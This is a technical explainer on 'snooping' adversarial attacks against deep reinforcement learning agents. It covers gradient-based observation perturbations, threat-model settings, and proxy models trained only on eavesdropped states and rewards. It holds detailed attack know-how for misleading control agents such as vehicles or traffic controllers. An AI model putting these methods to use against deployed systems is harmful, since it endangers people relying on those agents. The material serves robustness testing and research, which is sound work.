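# Snooping attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents without querying the victim

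## How a small change to an observation misleads a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to small, carefully computed changes to their input, which can produce a badly wrong output even where a person would see no difference. In a snooping attack, the attacker exploits this by reading and slightly altering the observations of a trained agent, called the victim, whose parameters no longer change. The attacker may also see the victim's rewards or actions, but cannot look inside its network or try out inputs on it. In the strict case, the attacker also has no access to the victim's environment. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) defined this kind of attacker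 and tested it against agents that play Atari video games.

Changes to observations are among the most heavily studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, according to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The basic technique comes from image classification and can be written in one line, but understanding it requires knowing what the agent does at each step and what its network computes.

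### The agent and its environment

At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ from the environment and takes an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ₊₁ and the next state sₜ₊₁. This loop is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

An agent playing an Atari game sees only the screen, not the emulator's internal memory. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed their network the last four frames, each converted to grey and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. Inkawhich and colleagues did the same and scaled every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. They call this stack of frames the state, but "observation" is more exact because an attacker who alters the frames changes what the agent sees without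 moving the ball or paddles in the game.

A policy, written π, is the rule that leads from an observation to an action. It may name a single action or give each action a probability. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps after the next reward counts for about 0.37 of a point. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state if the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

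Inkawhich and colleagues attacked agents trained with two algorithms. One of these, the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced, learns action values. Its network takes in the stacked frames and outputs one number for each available action (between 4 and 18 in the original games), and the trained agent takes the action with the highest number. During training, each estimate Q(s, a) moves toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm draws its training steps at random from a store of past play because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently. The training method was the same for every game, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

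Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns action probabilities directly. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) let the agent play for a while, then compute an advantage for each action it took, which is roughly how much better the outcome was than a learned value function had predicted. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. To limit each update, the objective gives no extra credit for moving an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old value. This fraction was 20% in their best-scoring setting.

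The attacker can treat both kinds of agent in much the same way. Each maps many thousands of pixel values to a few scores, and the effect of each pixel on those scores can be computed.

### Perturbations and their budgets

An observation perturbation is a quantity δ that the attacker adds to the observation. In the notation of Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, lightly adapted, one attacked step is:

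õₜ = oₜ + δₜ, aₜ = π(õₜ), sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ), with ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker can change only what the victim observes. The victim chooses its action from the altered observation õₜ, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state sₜ. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that navigates by GPS, where an error in the reported position can send it into a wall. A wrong action also changes what the agent faces next, so perturbations compound along an episode, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. This compounding does not occur when a classifier labels separate images.

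The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, and the changes it allows depend on the norm used to measure that size. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ, so an L∞ budget of 0.03 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.03. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An L2 budget allows many faint changes or a few strong ones.

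An attacker with full access to an agent can mislead it with very small changes to its observations. Zhang and colleagues used the victim's own gradients to change each pixel by at most 1/255, a single step on an 8-bit grey scale. An ordinary DQN agent that had won Pong by 21 points in all 50 episodes then lost by 21 points every time.

Perturbation budgets in different norms are easy to misread. Inkawhich and colleagues illustrate their perturbations on a Pong frame with ε = 0.03 in L∞ and ε = 2.4 in L2, but the L∞ budget allows a larger change when both are measured in L2. An observation holds 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers, so changing each by 0.03 gives an L2 length of 0.03 × √28,224 = 5.04, more than twice 2.4. An L2 budget of 2.4 is enough to move every number by about 0.014 or to turn five numbers from black to white, since √5 ≈ 2.24. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*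 (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) avoided the mismatch by multiplying the L2 budget by √d, where d is the number of inputs. Comparing results across the two norms requires that conversion.

The same ε can mean quite different things depending on the units. Fan and colleagues apply ε to raw sensor values, before any normalisation inside the victim, while Zhang and colleagues apply theirs to normalised states in simulated-robot tasks. Rounding can also erase a perturbation. Huang and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 in L∞ cut scores by half or more in many cases, but 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so it disappears if the altered image is converted back to 8-bit form. An attack that small works only if the attacker can change the pixel values after that conversion.

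### The fast gradient method

Suppose the model's output were a weighted sum w·x of its inputs. Adding δ to the inputs would change the output by w·δ. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the output would increase most if every input moved by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this total change grows with the number of inputs, since it equals εmn for n inputs with weights of average size m. For an Atari observation with 84×84×4 = 28,224 inputs, ε = 0.03 and an invented average weight size of 0.01, each input would contribute an average of 0.0003, and together they would change the output by about 8.5.

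A neural network is not a weighted sum. Over a short distance, though, its loss behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. Let J(x, y) be a loss that measures how far the model's output on x lies from a label y. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that raises this loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

For an L2 budget the attacker keeps the direction of the gradient and rescales its length to ε:

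x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ(x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂

The attack uses the gradient with respect to the network's input, rather than its parameters as in training, and leaves the parameters unchanged. It needs one gradient computation per observation, which makes it practical to attack every frame. The method is old for the field but still in use. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) includes it in a testing library for the algorithms DQN, PPO and SAC.

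One big step trusts the straight-line approximation over the whole distance. An attacker can instead take several small steps and recompute the gradient at each, which fits the model more closely. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that it fits too closely, so that the perturbation exploits peculiarities of one model and works less well on others. Their variant keeps a running direction g:

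gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The index t counts the attacker's steps on one observation, not steps of the game. The search starts from the clean observation with g = 0, and the step size is α = ε/T, so that T steps cannot exceed the budget. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients carries over to each step, and μ = 0 gives the plain iterative method. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, prevents one unusually large gradient from dominating the others. For an L2 budget, the second line becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂.

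Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on one image classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. The single-step method fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time, the plain iterative method 22.8% and the momentum variant 48.8%. On Inception v3 itself, both iterative methods succeeded every time, and the single-step method succeeded 72.3% of the time. Success against the model that supplied the gradients is therefore a poor guide to success against a different model. Both networks are classifiers trained on the same images, though, so the ranking may not hold for game-playing agents.

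### Where the label comes from

All these formulas require a label y. For a classifier, y is the correct category, but Pong doesn't come with a correct action for each frame. Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained agent plays well and used the action it rates highest as the label, so the loss measures how much the agent's output differs from that action.

DQN needed one more adjustment because its policy selects the action with the highest value. An infinitesimal change to the input almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the action values through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one and vary smoothly. They did this only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still took its highest-valued action. In image classification, where true labels exist, there is a separate reason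 to use the prediction as the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommends it because perturbations built from the true label can leak that label to a model trained on the perturbed images.

When a model predicts a quantity, such as future reward, using its own output as the label makes the error zero, and with a squared-error loss the gradient is zero too. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore add a small constant c to the output and use the result as the label. Under a squared-error loss, the gradient at the clean observation is −2c ∇ₓf(x), where f is the model's prediction, so for a positive c the attack pushes the prediction down.

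This procedure does not use the game's score. The attacker raises a loss, which may not change the chosen action, and a changed action may not lose the agent any points. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter little while the ball is moving away.

### When the gradient comes from another model

A proxy is any model that the attacker trains in place of the victim to compute perturbations. The attacker hopes these perturbations transfer, meaning that they also change what the victim does. A toy case with three inputs shows how a rather poor proxy can still be useful. Suppose the victim's loss is exactly linear with gradient (3, −1, 0.5), the proxy's loss has gradient (1, −2, −0.2), and the L∞ budget is 0.1.

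| Source of the signs | Step | Change in the victim's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's gradient | (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Proxy's gradient | (+0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Random signs | ±0.1 for each input | 0 on average |

The proxy has every size wrong and one of the three signs wrong, but it still achieves 78% of the best possible increase in the victim's loss because the wrong sign is on the input that matters least. If only the first input's sign had been wrong, the step would have lowered the victim's loss by 0.15. Goodfellow and colleagues state the general condition that the perturbation must have a positive dot product with the gradient of the victim's loss and ε must be large enough.

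A random guess does as well as the proxy a quarter of the time with three inputs, but almost never with 28,224. If all entries of the victim's gradient were the same size, random signs would typically produce a change about 1/168 the size of the largest possible increase, and it would be downward as often as upward. A proxy that got just 51% of the signs right, with its errors scattered at random, would achieve about 2% of the largest increase. That is more than three times the typical effect of random signs, and it would almost always be in the harmful direction. The proxy has less advantage over random signs when observations are small. Mohan and colleagues use a lunar-landing task with eight inputs, where the same arithmetic gives random signs about a third of the largest effect.

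For image classifiers, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measures how well two models agree by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, and finds that pairs with a higher cosine tend to have more similar perturbations. In the toy case the cosine is 0.68. The measure is only relative, because the damage also depends on the size of the victim's gradient.

The straight-line picture is only an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on image classifiers and found that a clean input and its fast-gradient counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The toy figures therefore explain why a step in roughly the right direction can work, but they do not predict how much a real victim will lose. They also do not prove that noise is harmless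 to a real agent, so a tester has to measure its effect.

In practice, the attacker needs a gradient. A white-box attacker computes it from the victim's own network. An attacker who can query the victim can feed it chosen inputs, record its outputs and train a copy on them. Fan and colleagues count any run of the victim's network during the attacker's training or search for a perturbation as a query, and a snooping attacker makes none. The snooping attacker must therefore differentiate another model, trained only on overheard signals to predict the next frame, the coming reward or the victim's next action. That model's gradient must point the same way as the victim's on enough of the inputs that matter.

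## Deciding what the attacker is allowed to see

An attack is usually called "black-box" if it doesn't use the victim's parameters, but that label leaves out most of what a tester needs to know. Huang and colleagues tested two black-box attackers against Atari agents. Only one knew the victim's training algorithm and its settings. Both could train their own agents in the victim's game, which a snooping attacker cannot do.

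Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted attacks by whether the attacker needs the victim's architecture, its parameters or the ability to query it. Of the attacks they label black-box, only the transfer-based attack needs no queries. They mention in the text that it needs the original training environment, but their summary table has no column for this requirement, so the attack looks like the least demanding one in the table.

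A tester can avoid this confusion by answering four questions separately before running anything:

- Which signals does the attacker read: the victim's states, its actions, its rewards?
- Can the attacker try inputs on the victim?
- Can the attacker train models in the victim's environment or a copy of it?
- Which parts of the observation can the attacker alter?

Access to the environment helps an attacker more in reinforcement learning than the equivalent access does in image classification, where an attacker who wants to imitate a classifier can often collect similar images. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that an attacker can't do the same in reinforcement learning, because each new state depends on the current state and the agent's action. A recording shows only what followed the actions the victim took, but an attacker with access to the environment can also try other actions and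 see what follows.

### The four snooping settings

Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the trained agent chooses an action. The server sends the action back over a separate channel, and rewards may come from various other sources. Encryption or private channels may protect some of these signals, even from an attacker who has broken into the camera feed.

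Snooping attacks fall into four settings, each named after the signals the attacker reads. The attacker reads only states in S, states and rewards in SR, states and actions in SA, and all three in SRA. In every setting, the attacker can alter the states but has no access to the environment, so it cannot train a surrogate agent. An attacker who controls a vehicle's camera feed but cannot decrypt the commands sent back to the vehicle is in S, or in SR if it has found a source of rewards.

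An attacker in SRA can use any proxy designed for the other three settings. The four settings still can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because an attacker sees rewards in SR and actions in SA, and can't use a proxy that learns from whichever of the two is hidden.

The paper's abstract misleadingly describes an attacker who "can only eavesdrop on the action and reward signals", which sounds as if the states were hidden. The body of the paper defines an attacker who always intercepts the states and may also intercept actions and rewards. A tester who worked from the abstract alone would withhold the states, which every proxy takes as input.

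Hiding the rewards conceals what the victim is trying to achieve. Inkawhich and colleagues explain that in a game, the attacker then has no explicit way to tell winning from losing. Hiding the actions conceals how each one changes the state and how many there are. The attacker would not know, for example, whether an Atari agent chooses among 4 actions or 18.

An attacker who cannot record rewards or actions may still be able to infer them from the states. In Pong, for example, the screen displays the score, and a paddle that moves up between two frames reveals the action. The settings restrict only which signals the attacker can record and use as training labels. If the tester uses knowledge of the game to design a proxy for S, the tester should say so in the access statement.

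### Where overheard rewards would come from

A frozen agent chooses each action from the observation alone, so it does not need rewards to run. After training, there may be no reward signal on any channel, and an attacker in SR would then have to get rewards from somewhere else.

A displayed score is the easiest source. Failing that, the attacker may be able to measure the outcome that the reward was designed to capture. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attack an agent that controls the lights at a four-way intersection. For each of eight lanes, the agent observes the length of the queue and how long the vehicle at its head has waited. Its reward is the improvement in the totals since the last decision:

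r = (previous wait − current wait) / 200 + (previous queue − current queue) / 40

If the total wait fell from 120 to 80 seconds and the total queue from 18 to 14 vehicles, the reward would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Someone who could see every lane and knew the formula could calculate this reward without interacting with the controller. The attacker that Saleh and colleagues study could not, because it sees only the lanes on its own approach. Their attack does not use rewards.

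The attacker may also have snooped on rewards earlier, while the operators were logging them during training or a trial run. The attacker wants to predict the final policy's future reward, so rewards from a trial of the finished agent would work well. Training rewards are less useful because they reflect earlier versions of the policy.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, assume that the attacker knows the reward function. If the attacker does not know it, they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that such methods would need all three signals, which would make them little help in SR.

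SR is therefore plausible for games and for systems whose results outsiders can measure. It is much harder to justify for a vehicle whose reward was a formula inside a training program. SA is often more natural for physical machines because their actions are visible. Saleh and colleagues, for instance, treat the current phase of the traffic lights as public. Anyone who reports an SR result should explain how the attacker would get the rewards.

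### What counts as a query

Fan and colleagues use "query" to mean any run of the victim made to train the attack or search for a perturbation. Neither recording the victim during its ordinary operation nor the final attacked run counts as a query. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) makes the same distinction in image classification, defining a transfer attack as one that makes no queries to the target while generating its perturbations.

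An attacker who can query the victim can learn far more than one who only eavesdrops. One attack that Xiao and colleagues tested estimates the victim's gradient by moving each input slightly up and then slightly down, and running the victim both times. That takes 2n runs for n inputs, or 56,448 for an Atari observation of 28,224 numbers. They consider it too slow for real-time use. In another of their attacks, the attacker trains an imitation of a DQN agent on the values the victim assigns to all its actions, whereas an eavesdropper in SA sees only the action the victim chose.

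Deciding what the attacker may see is harder once the attack begins. The victim acts on an altered observation, and a snooping attacker reads every state, so it learns from the next state how the victim responded without requesting anything extra. A strict attacker ignores this feedback. It finishes training its proxy before the attack and computes each perturbation from the current observation. An adaptive attacker would compare the victim's response with the proxy's prediction, then retrain the proxy or drop the perturbations that failed, which would make each attacked step equivalent to a query.

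Behzadan and Munir built an attack of this kind against a DQN agent that was still learning to play Pong. At each step, the attacker records the state, action, reward and next state. It uses a replica of the victim's network to perturb the next state, updates the replica, and only then shows the victim the perturbed state. The victim's next action is a response to that perturbation, and the attacker records it and uses it in the next update. People could disagree about whether these steps count as queries, but a result that depends on them is not evidence about what an attacker can do by passively listening.

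A real attacker would have no reason to ignore useful feedback, so a strict test may understate the danger. But it measures what eavesdropping alone can achieve. A tester who wants both measurements should run the strict attack first and report the adaptive one separately.

### A "no-box" attack that practises on the victim

Labels that sound stricter than "black-box" need the same scrutiny. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2024, published at ICLR 2026), Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma call an attacker black-box if it sees the victim's inputs and actions, and no-box if it sees only the inputs. Judged only by the signals they see, these attackers are SA and S, but both train by running the victim on false inputs.

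The attacker aims to make the victim carry out a chosen behaviour, such as opening a window that the victim has learned to close. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of the desired behaviour. It trains an adversarial policy, a network that receives the true state s and outputs a false state ŝ within the perturbation budget. The victim acts on ŝ, and the environment moves to a new state. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the victim's resulting behaviour from the recordings, and the adversarial policy earns reward for making the two hard to tell apart.

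From the adversarial policy's side, the victim is simply part of the environment. The probability of reaching the next state s′ is

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

where π is the victim's policy and p gives the environment's own transition probabilities. The attacker does not need the gradient of π. It does need samples of s′, and in this method it gets them by running the victim on ŝ in the environment. Fan and colleagues accordingly list the attack as one that requires queries.

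In the no-box version, the discriminator receives pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. Yamabe and colleagues compared the two versions on ten simulated robot tasks, scoring each by the reward the victim earned for the attacker's task. Hiding the actions lowered the average score by at most about 10%. When the attacker wanted the window closed, the no-box version scored 4,036 and the black-box version 3,962, against 947 for random noise. Opening the window was much harder. The no-box version scored 557, the black-box version 566 and random noise 322, while an agent trained for that task scored 4,508.

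Yamabe and colleagues attribute the small gap between the versions to the tasks' deterministic transitions, which make the next state predictable even without the action. On all ten tasks, both versions also beat a white-box attack that used the victim's gradients to optimise each step separately, so training against the victim can evidently help an attacker more than access to its parameters. The experiment shows that seeing the actions adds little when the attacker can train freely against the victim, but it doesn't test what an attacker who can only eavesdrop could do in the same tasks. Yamabe and colleagues also warn that adversarial policies are less effective when the observations are images.

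### What the attacker can alter, and when

Xiao and colleagues describe how an attacker could reach the observations through malicious software in the program that processes camera images, or by interfering with the wireless link between a robot and its computer. Either way, the attacker has to act before the victim does. In Behzadan and Munir's version of Pong, the agent received a frame every eighth of a second, which leaves the attacker at most that long to read the frame, compute a perturbation and deliver it. They note that an attacker could gain time by delaying the observation or predicting the next state.

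Attacks also differ in which part of the observation the attacker can change. Inkawhich and colleagues perturb the whole stack of four frames. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) allow changes only to the newest frame, on the grounds that the agent has already stored the older ones. With 84 × 84 frames, the attacker then chooses 7,056 pixel values at each step instead of 28,224. Earlier perturbations remain in the stack, but the attacker can no longer adjust them.

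Physical limits can restrict the attacker even more. In Saleh and colleagues' study, the attacker can raise 2 of the 16 numbers in the traffic controller's observation by reporting vehicles that do not exist. It cannot lower them because it cannot make real vehicles disappear.

Some attackers can alter observations without reading them. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies two attackers against teams of agents. The first reads and perturbs the observations, like someone intercepting messages in transit. The second only perturbs them, like someone broadcasting a false GPS signal without knowing the true reading. The second attacker has less access than S allows, but still knows the number of agents, the size of their observations and the range of permitted values.

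### Access in nine studies

The table lists what each attack uses. The columns for actions and rewards cover only the victim's own signals, not the rewards an attacker collects while training in an environment. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* has a split entry because Behzadan and Hsu (2019) tested two attacks. They trained an attacking agent against the victim in the first, and in the second they computed perturbations on an imitation of the victim and passed them to the victim itself.

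| Study | States | Actions | Rewards | Environment | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, black-box attacks | During the attack | No | No | Yes | No |
| Behzadan and Munir | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borderline: learns from the attacked run |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, proxies | Yes | In SA and SRA | In SR and SRA | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
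| Behzadan and Hsu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a replica | First attack yes, second no |
| Andam and colleagues | First attacker yes, second no | No | No | No | No |
| Yamabe and colleagues | Yes | Black-box yes, no-box no | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in recordings | No | Yes, a matching task | No |
| Saleh and colleagues | One approach of four | Yes | No | No | No |

In only four of these studies, by Inkawhich, Zhao, Andam and Saleh and their respective colleagues, does the attacker neither query the victim nor use the environment. Zhao's attacker fits SA, and Saleh's fits a version of SA with most of the state hidden. Andam's first attacker fits S, but with several victims at once. Fan's attacker makes no queries but trains its own policy in a matching environment, so Fan's results do not show what an attacker limited to snooping could do.

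Published tables of the access each attack needs can misclassify individual studies. Fan and colleagues list Behzadan and Hsu's work among attacks that need queries and no access to the environment. But Behzadan and Hsu assume a replica of the environment, and their second attack computes its perturbations without running the victim.

Reports should also state how much of the victim's behaviour the attacker observed. Behzadan and Hsu recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, and Andam and colleagues usually recorded 5,000. Saleh and colleagues used two episodes. Inkawhich and colleagues repeatedly filled a buffer with 100,000 recorded steps and trained on it.

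A complete statement for an SA test on Pong could be short. The attacker records 100,000 observations and chosen actions while the frozen victim plays normally. It sees no reward signal, has no copy of the game and never runs the victim on an input of its own. During the attacked run, it may change each number in the four-frame stack by up to 0.01 after the frames are scaled to between 0 and 1. It does not update its proxy during this run.

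## Training a proxy from states and rewards

An attacker who records states but not actions can't train a copy of the victim's policy, because the copy would have to learn from those actions. The attacker must instead train a model on a different task and use its gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues built two proxies for this. The psychic predicts the next state from the current one, so the attacker can train it on states alone. The assessor predicts the reward the victim will collect, so the attacker must record rewards too.

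### The gradient the attacker wants

Because the fast gradient method ignores the size of a proxy's gradient, that gradient has to match the victim's only in shape. Inkawhich and colleagues express this aim as a search for the proxy M that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓJ_M(xᵢ, yᵢ) − λ ∇ₓJ_T(xᵢ, zᵢ)‖

The xᵢ are N observations. J_M is the proxy's loss and yᵢ is its label. J_T is the victim's training loss and zᵢ is a label from the victim's output. The scale factor λ is an unknown constant.

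An attacker can't train a proxy on this objective, because it contains the victim's gradient, and anyone who could compute that gradient would not need a proxy. Inkawhich and colleagues present the objective as a theoretical aim and choose the proxies' tasks by judgement. The objective also requires λ to be positive, which they do not state. If λ were zero, a proxy with no gradient would score perfectly, and if λ were negative, so would a proxy whose perturbations lower the victim's loss.

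A tester who owns the victim can measure how close a proxy comes, most conveniently with the cosine between the proxy's gradient and the victim's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* shows that, if the victim's loss is roughly linear over the budget, this cosine is the share of the white-box increase in loss that the proxy achieves. A white-box L2 step of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂, where g is the victim's gradient, and an equal step along the proxy's gradient raises it by ε‖g‖₂ times the cosine. The proxy in the earlier toy case had a cosine of 0.68, so under an L2 budget it would raise the loss 68% as much as the victim's own gradient would.

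The tester should compute this only after training the proxy. If the tester used it to choose between proxies, the attack would depend on the victim's parameters and would no longer be a snooping attack.

Inkawhich and colleagues compared saliency maps on an example from the submarine game Seaquest. These maps show which parts of a frame most affect each proxy's output, but not whether brightening a pixel pushes the proxy's loss and the victim's loss in the same direction, which the researchers did not measure.

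### Why a related task might be enough

Earlier work on image classifiers explained transfer by similar decision boundaries, meaning that two models switch from one category to another at similar inputs. Inkawhich and colleagues hypothesize that transfer requires only that the proxy and victim extract and use similar features of the input, and that a proxy trained on a task related to the victim's will do so. The proxy's output could then be very different from the victim's. A psychic, for example, outputs thousands of pixels, while a DQN agent outputs at most 18 action values.

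The idea is plausible for a game like Pong. A model has to find the ball to predict where it will be next, and the victim has to find it to decide where to move, so both should be sensitive to the pixels around the ball. But the attack also needs the signs of their gradients to agree, which this shared sensitivity does not guarantee.

Some theory supports the hypothesis. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, ask whether two models fooled by the same inputs also share useful knowledge. They measure shared knowledge by freezing a source model, adding a trainable affine layer (a weighted sum plus a constant) and testing how well the result reproduces a target model. They prove that for small perturbations, adversarial transfer and knowledge transfer each indicate the other. The link between them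 is the distance between the target's gradient and the gradient of the source with its best affine layer. Making this distance small closely resembles the aim of Inkawhich and colleagues, with an affine layer in place of the scale factor. The affine layer also allows the two models to have different numbers of outputs.

The theory fits snooping only loosely. It assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but an attacked agent's mistakes change its later inputs. It also fits the assessor poorly, because the assessor has a single output, and an affine function of one number can't reproduce several action values that vary independently, however well the assessor predicts reward.

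Some evidence also suggests that attacks may not transfer well even when the proxy and victim are trained on the same task. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the input regions to which image classifiers are adversarially sensitive. The similarity was near zero for pairs of ordinarily trained classifiers and consistently positive only among classifiers trained to resist attack. Transfer was weak outside that group. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that transfer depends on both the smoothness of the attacker's model and the similarity of its gradients to the victim's, and that the two trade off. The most accurate proxy therefore may not produce the most effective attacks. The hypothesis is a reasonable guide to choosing a task, but each proxy still needs to be tested against a victim.

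### The psychic

The psychic's training data needs no labelling, since each recorded state serves as the answer for the one before it. Inkawhich and colleagues define the psychic by

psychic(sₜ) ≈ E[P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)], averaged over actions aₜ chosen by the victim's policy

They present it as a version of earlier frame predictors, which receive the action as an input and minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels:

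L = average of ‖psychic(sₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

The formula describes a probability distribution over next states, but the network outputs one picture. Under a squared-error loss, the best single picture is the average of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose that in some state the victim moves its paddle up 70% of the time and leaves it alone otherwise. If a pixel is covered by the paddle only after it moves up, and has brightness 1 when covered and 0 when not, the best prediction for that pixel is 0.7, the probability that the victim moves up. If the victim always makes the same choice in a given state, the predicted paddle is sharp and its position reveals the action.

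To predict where the paddle will be in the next frame, the psychic has to infer what the victim will do from the same pixels the victim uses. It can therefore learn something about the victim's policy without ever seeing an action.

The loss treats the pixels of other moving objects in the same way. The fish in Seaquest swim whatever the victim does, but a psychic has to predict them as well, so its gradient mixes sensitivity to the victim's choice with sensitivity to everything else in motion. In the saliency maps that Inkawhich and colleagues drew, the psychic responded to anything that moved, including the submarine, fish and divers. On a Pong frame, its perturbations picked out the ball and paddles but were less concentrated there than those of the other proxies. Its attacks were also generally weaker, except in Breakout, where Inkawhich and colleagues consider the next frame fully predictable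 from the current one.

*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh et al., 2015) provides the closest independent evidence on how well such a model can predict. Oh et al. built Atari frame predictors that receive the player's action and, for comparison, trained one that receives only the last four frames, which makes it almost the same as a psychic proxy. This model followed the other objects but failed to predict the one the player controlled. In Seaquest, the submarine disappeared from its predictions after a few steps.

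A psychic's prediction task is easier in two ways. It predicts only one step ahead, whereas Oh and colleagues fed their model's predictions back into it for 100 steps or more. Their recorded player also took a random action 30% of the time, which no model could predict, while a frozen victim follows its policy. So their result shows how a psychic could fail more than how well one is likely to perform.

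This failure barely changes the loss. Oh and colleagues found that, outside Seaquest, the model without actions had a squared error not much worse than that of the full models, because the controlled object fills so little of the screen. Suppose a paddle is 2 pixels wide and 8 tall, differs from the background by 0.5 in brightness, and moves up by one pixel while the psychic predicts that it stays put. Four of the frame's 7,056 pixels are then wrong, two at the top of the paddle and two at the bottom, so the mean squared error is 4 × 0.25 / 7,056, or about 0.00014. An error that small has little effect on training, even though it concerns the only part of the picture that reveals the victim's action. The full models of Oh and colleagues had trouble with the bullets in Space Invaders for the same reason, since they are also small.

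### The assessor

The assessor estimates V(sₜ), the value of a state under the victim's policy. Inkawhich and colleagues train it on returns that the victim earned. The attacker records the reward after each state. When the episode ends, the attacker computes the returns from last to first, since each return equals the next reward plus γ times the following return, and then standardises them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

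In an invented five-step Pong episode, the victim wins a point and then loses one. With γ = 0.9, chosen to keep the numbers readable, the returns have a mean of −0.277 and a standard deviation of 0.551.

| State | Reward that follows | Discounted return | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.171 = 0.154 | 0.78 |
| s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.190 = 0.171 | 0.81 |
| s₂ | +1 | 1 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = 0.190 | 0.85 |
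| s₃ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.900 | −1.13 |
| s₄ | −1 | −1.000 | −1.31 |

The target drops sharply between s₂ and s₃, although the screen may hardly have changed apart from the score. To fit these targets, an assessor must detect signs on the screen that a point is about to be won or lost.

The description of the method suggests that it standardises the targets separately for each episode. If so, an episode that the victim wins easily and one that it loses badly both have an average target of zero, so the assessor learns which moments were better than others within an episode but not whether the victim was winning. Standardising over the whole recording would keep the difference between wins and losses. A tester should say which version they used.

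The assessor minimises a Huber loss. With the common threshold of 1, the loss for an error e is ½e² when |e| is at most 1, and |e| − ½ beyond that. If the assessor predicts 0.7 for s₄, the error is 2.01 and the loss is 1.51, compared with 2.02 for half the squared error. The slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a few returns far from the assessor's predictions can't dominate training.

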